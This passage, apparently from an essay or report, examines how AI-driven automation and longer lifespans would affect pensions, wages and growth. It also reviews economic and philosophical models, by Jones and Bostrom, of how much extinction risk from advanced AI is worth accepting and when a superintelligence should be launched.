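| Delayed aging | +16% | +6% | +1% |
| No aging, work from 20 on | +74% | +27% | +4% |
| No aging, retirement at 65 | −92% | −33% | −5% |

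With ten machine workers per person, average income would be almost 19 times the baseline, and the share of people who work would hardly affect it. Even an ageless society where people retired at 65 would lose only 5 percent of that income.

Added frail years could still matter a great deal to people who own no machines. In this example wages stay where they were, and nearly all the new income goes to the owners of capital. If the owners paid no tax and pensions still came out of wages, the added years would more than double the share of pay that workers spend on pensions, just as they would without machines. But a tax of about 8 percent on the machines' earnings would be enough to give everyone, working or not, the baseline average income. With only one machine worker per person, the same payment would require a tax of 84 percent.

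As machines replace labor, a society's ability to support people who don't work depends less on the ratio of workers to dependents and more on who owns capital and how it is taxed. Governments could tax the income machines generate, or people could own shares in the machines through pension funds. Neither is certain to happen, since owners may move their capital abroad or use their wealth to resist taxes.

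### A model of AI and longer retirements

Machines that can do every job are an extreme case. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) instead models AI as a separate kind of capital that replaces workers in some tasks and makes them more productive in others. The effect on workers depends on how easily companies can swap AI for labor, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. If this elasticity is above 1, more AI lowers labor's share of national income, and if it is above about 3, more AI also lowers wages.

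Yango sets the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor at 2, so as AI capital grows, workers get a smaller share of a larger output. With 10 percent more AI capital, output rises by 1.4 percent and wages by 0.35 percent, while labor's share falls from 53 percent to about 52.5 percent. A value of 2 is higher than the estimates Yango cites, which run from 0.4 to 1.3, but those estimates describe how companies have replaced workers with ordinary capital. AI that can do whole jobs could be a much closer substitute, so even 2 may be too low.

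The model also simulates a small, temporary rise in longevity. Workers save more for a longer retirement, so they cut their spending by about 0.2 percent, work slightly more and have slightly fewer children. The savings pay for new capital, which raises output by up to 0.3 percent and wages by about 0.14 percent. The old-age ratio rises more than any other variable in the model, because more people survive into retirement and fewer children are born to replace workers. People are worse off at first because they have to save more, but the loss shrinks as wages rise.

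People in the model work in one period and are retired in the next, so living longer only lengthens retirement. The model therefore doesn't simulate delayed aging. It is closer to the case of added frail years, and it suggests that extra saving can offset part of the burden. If people could work during the added years, they would need to save less.

In the model, longer retirements also lower interest rates because people save more, while better AI raises them because companies want more capital. AI could therefore offset some of the fall in returns that Benzell and colleagues expect as populations age, which would help retirees who live on their savings.

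AI has to raise productivity across the whole economy for any of this to matter much. The evidence is clearest for individual workers. Yango cites field studies in which generative AI made people considerably more productive, especially inexperienced workers. He also cites an estimate that the American AI sector's output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. The whole American economy grew by only 2 to 3 percent a year in that period, so AI had not yet replaced much of the country's labor.

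In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Amodei mentions hearing that even half a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year would transform the projections for Social Security and Medicare. Over 30 years, that extra growth would raise income by 16 percent, as much as delayed aging does in the simple cases. Pension finances would improve by less, because new American pensions rise with wages.

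### The forecast of doubled lifespans

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, expects "powerful AI" to produce 50 to 100 years' worth of biological progress in five to ten years, and human lifespan to double to about 150 as part of it. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines powerful AI as systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run as millions of copies. He thought it might come as early as 2026, and in that case the doubling would happen between 2031 and 2036. At Davos in January 2025 he called the doubling "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

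Amodei argues that most progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make these discoveries, and often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. He concludes that a lack of talent limits the rate of discovery, and that AI could raise that rate at least tenfold.

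This is a reasonable argument for faster biology in general, but a weaker one for a lifespan of 150. Amodei points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so a second doubling would continue the trend. But much of the first doubling came from preventing deaths in childhood, a gain that can't be repeated. To add 70 years by postponing decline, a treatment would have to cut the risk of death from aging about 430-fold at any given age. Amodei acknowledges that the biology is different but still relies on the trend. He also mentions drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and turtles that live for 200 years. The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but they don't show that a drug could give a human adult a long life.

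Amodei expects the ratio of working-age to retired people to "change drastically", which he thinks would greatly improve the finances of Social Security and Medicare. If people lived to 150 and worked until 135, 77 percent of the population would be working, but if they still retired at 65, only 30 percent would be, and each worker would have more than two dependents.

Later in the essay, though, he predicts that AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that most people may have nothing to contribute to the economy. In that case, a high ratio of workers to dependents would matter little. He suggests that a universal basic income might be part of the answer, and says that no one has yet imagined the rest well. Until AI reaches that point, he expects people to stay useful by doing whatever it can't, especially physical work. Healthy 90-year-olds could do some of that work, so longer working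 lives might be most valuable in the decades before machines can do everything.

### What AI can and can't speed up

AI has so far done more for drug discovery than for slowing aging. Shimabukuro (2026), writing with ChatGPT's help in June 2026, judged that AI had clearly sped up work such as modeling proteins and designing molecules, but that clinical evidence did not yet support the forecast of doubled lifespans. A few months later, encouraging aging-clock results came out for rentosertib, an AI-designed lung drug, but they don't show that it slows aging.

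Some delays in research don't depend on intelligence. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of long-term effects in people can take decades. This is why Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year. But he thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect any benefit. Approval is faster when something works very well, as with the Covid vaccines, which took nine months.

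A treatment for aging could work perfectly and still be hard to test. Suppose a drug stops aging completely from the day people start taking it. Researchers give it to 1,000 people aged 50 and a placebo to another 1,000. If the risk of death follows the Gompertz curve, about 35 people in the placebo group and 28 in the treated group will die within five years. A gap of seven deaths could easily be chance. With 70-year-olds, the numbers would be about 181 and 148, a gap only just large enough to detect.

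A treatment that *reversed* aging would be much easier to test. If it gave 70-year-olds the death risk of 50-year-olds, about 6 of the 1,000 treated people would die in the first year, compared with 33 in the placebo group. So AI could deliver rejuvenation for old people sooner than a preventive drug for the middle-aged, even if the preventive drug were easier to invent.

Amodei thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable measure of biological age, one that a drug could improve only by slowing aging. Such a measure would let researchers try many drugs quickly, but they would still have to check it against how long people live. Amodei notes that we might double the human lifespan within ten years and not know it yet.

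### How much risk longer lives are worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studies a choice between using advanced AI and never using it. He assumes that the AI would raise economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, but might kill everyone as soon as people switched it on. He then calculates the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

If the AI brings only economic growth, the acceptable risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer, which Jones measures with a number, γ. When γ is close to 1, each doubling of income adds about the same amount of well-being, and a 35 percent risk is acceptable. When γ is 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling, however high income rises, and the acceptable risk falls to 4.9 or 1.9 percent. At those values, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1 or 2.6 percent.

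If the AI also halves the yearly risk of death from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, doubling the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent when γ is 2 and 26.5 percent when γ is 3. Extra income is worth less and less as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way.

Most of the increase comes from a short calculation. Jones adds up the well-being of everyone who is ever alive and gives less weight to later years. If every year of life is equally good, the total is proportional to

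1/(d + m)

where m is the yearly risk of death and d is the rate at which the future loses weight, minus the birth rate. Jones sets d at 1 percent. Halving m changes the total from 1/0.02 = 50 to 1/0.015 = 66.7. A 25 percent chance of losing everything brings 66.7 back down to 50, so longer life alone justifies a risk of 25 percent.

Jones finds that giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk of extinction to about 91 percent if AI both brings wealth and halves the death rate, but lowers it if AI brings only wealth. The birth rate in his model stays the same, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and the extra people come to dominate the total.

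Jones argues that the result doesn't require endless growth. In his second example, the same number of people are born every year and their lifespan doubles. The population ends up twice as large, and a 50 percent risk of extinction is acceptable. But this example also lets longer lives increase the population. If the population had to stay the same size, because of crowding for instance, births would fall by half and the total years of life would not change. On the total view, doubling lifespans would then not be worth any risk of extinction, unless the years themselves got better.

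Jones mentions two other reasons for caution. It may be better to wait until AI is safer. And his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although many people think extinction is much worse.

### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist and asks when launching an AI far more capable than any human would be best for them. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive today will die within decades if nothing changes.

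He assumes that the average person has 40 years left now, and would have about 1,400 if AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the AI kills everybody, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, as in the delayed-aging case, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the fraction of people who die. The inequality would therefore favor a treatment certain to kill 97 of every 100 people, because the three survivors would live long enough to raise the average from 40 years to 42. Few people would accept such a treatment. The 97 percent limit also depends heavily on how much people discount future years. If they value each year 3 percent less than the year before, the limit falls to 44 percent.

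Most of the paper is about when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5 percent), m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.07 percent) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. For an AI that starts with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, this gives:

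| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

People should wait longest when safety improves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if safety hardly improves, and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast.

These waits are too short, because the model overestimates how many people would die during a delay. In the model, everyone has the same constant risk of death and an average of 40 years left, so 2.5 percent of people die each year. But real deaths are concentrated among the old, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. With real death rates, the best wait in the second row would be about 15 to 20 years.

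Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the AI exists, when researchers can study the real system, so he suggests developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use. Giving priority to the worst off favors a shorter wait, because old and sick people have the least time left. The view that a life is already full at around 70 favors a longer one, though Bostrom rejects that view for people who would be young and healthy again. His models assume that everyone gets the treatment at once. If poor countries got it 20 years late, their people would face the full risk of extinction but receive less of the benefit.

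Some people who stand to gain from faster AI development oppose it. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

### Whether future people count

Person-affecting views support much more haste in developing AI than the total view does. The difference is greatest if people would eventually find a treatment for aging without dangerous AI. Jones's model and Bostrom's simplest model both leave out this possibility.

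Suppose AI could double lifespans from 80 to 160 years today, and that humanity will otherwise survive for another 10,000 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking if every year of life is equally good.

| Who counts | Only AI can double lifespans | Other research would do it in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 67% | 42% |
| Everyone, same number of births | 50% | 0.25% |
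| Everyone, same number alive | 0% | 0% |

If only people alive now count, the second column is lower because those under 30 would live long enough to get the later treatment anyway. When future people count too, the fall from 50 percent to 0.25 percent is far larger because getting the treatment 50 years sooner adds little value compared with 10,000 years of future lives.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Astronomical Waste*, more than 20 years before his paper on timing. He argued that delaying advanced technology prevents an enormous number of future lives, but that utilitarians should still try to make progress as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible. He doesn't retract this in the new paper. He leaves future generations for separate work and says that the paper's results don't support any particular policy on their own.

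Research on aging that doesn't depend on superintelligence looks good on both kinds of view. It would save many of the people who have most to lose from a delay, and so make it easier to be patient about AI. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence would then be about as deadly as waiting nine and a half years is now. He doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, since new medicines have to pass trials and reach billions of people. But the prospect of such a treatment would be enough to justify a longer wait, because people could already expect to live to see a safer launch.
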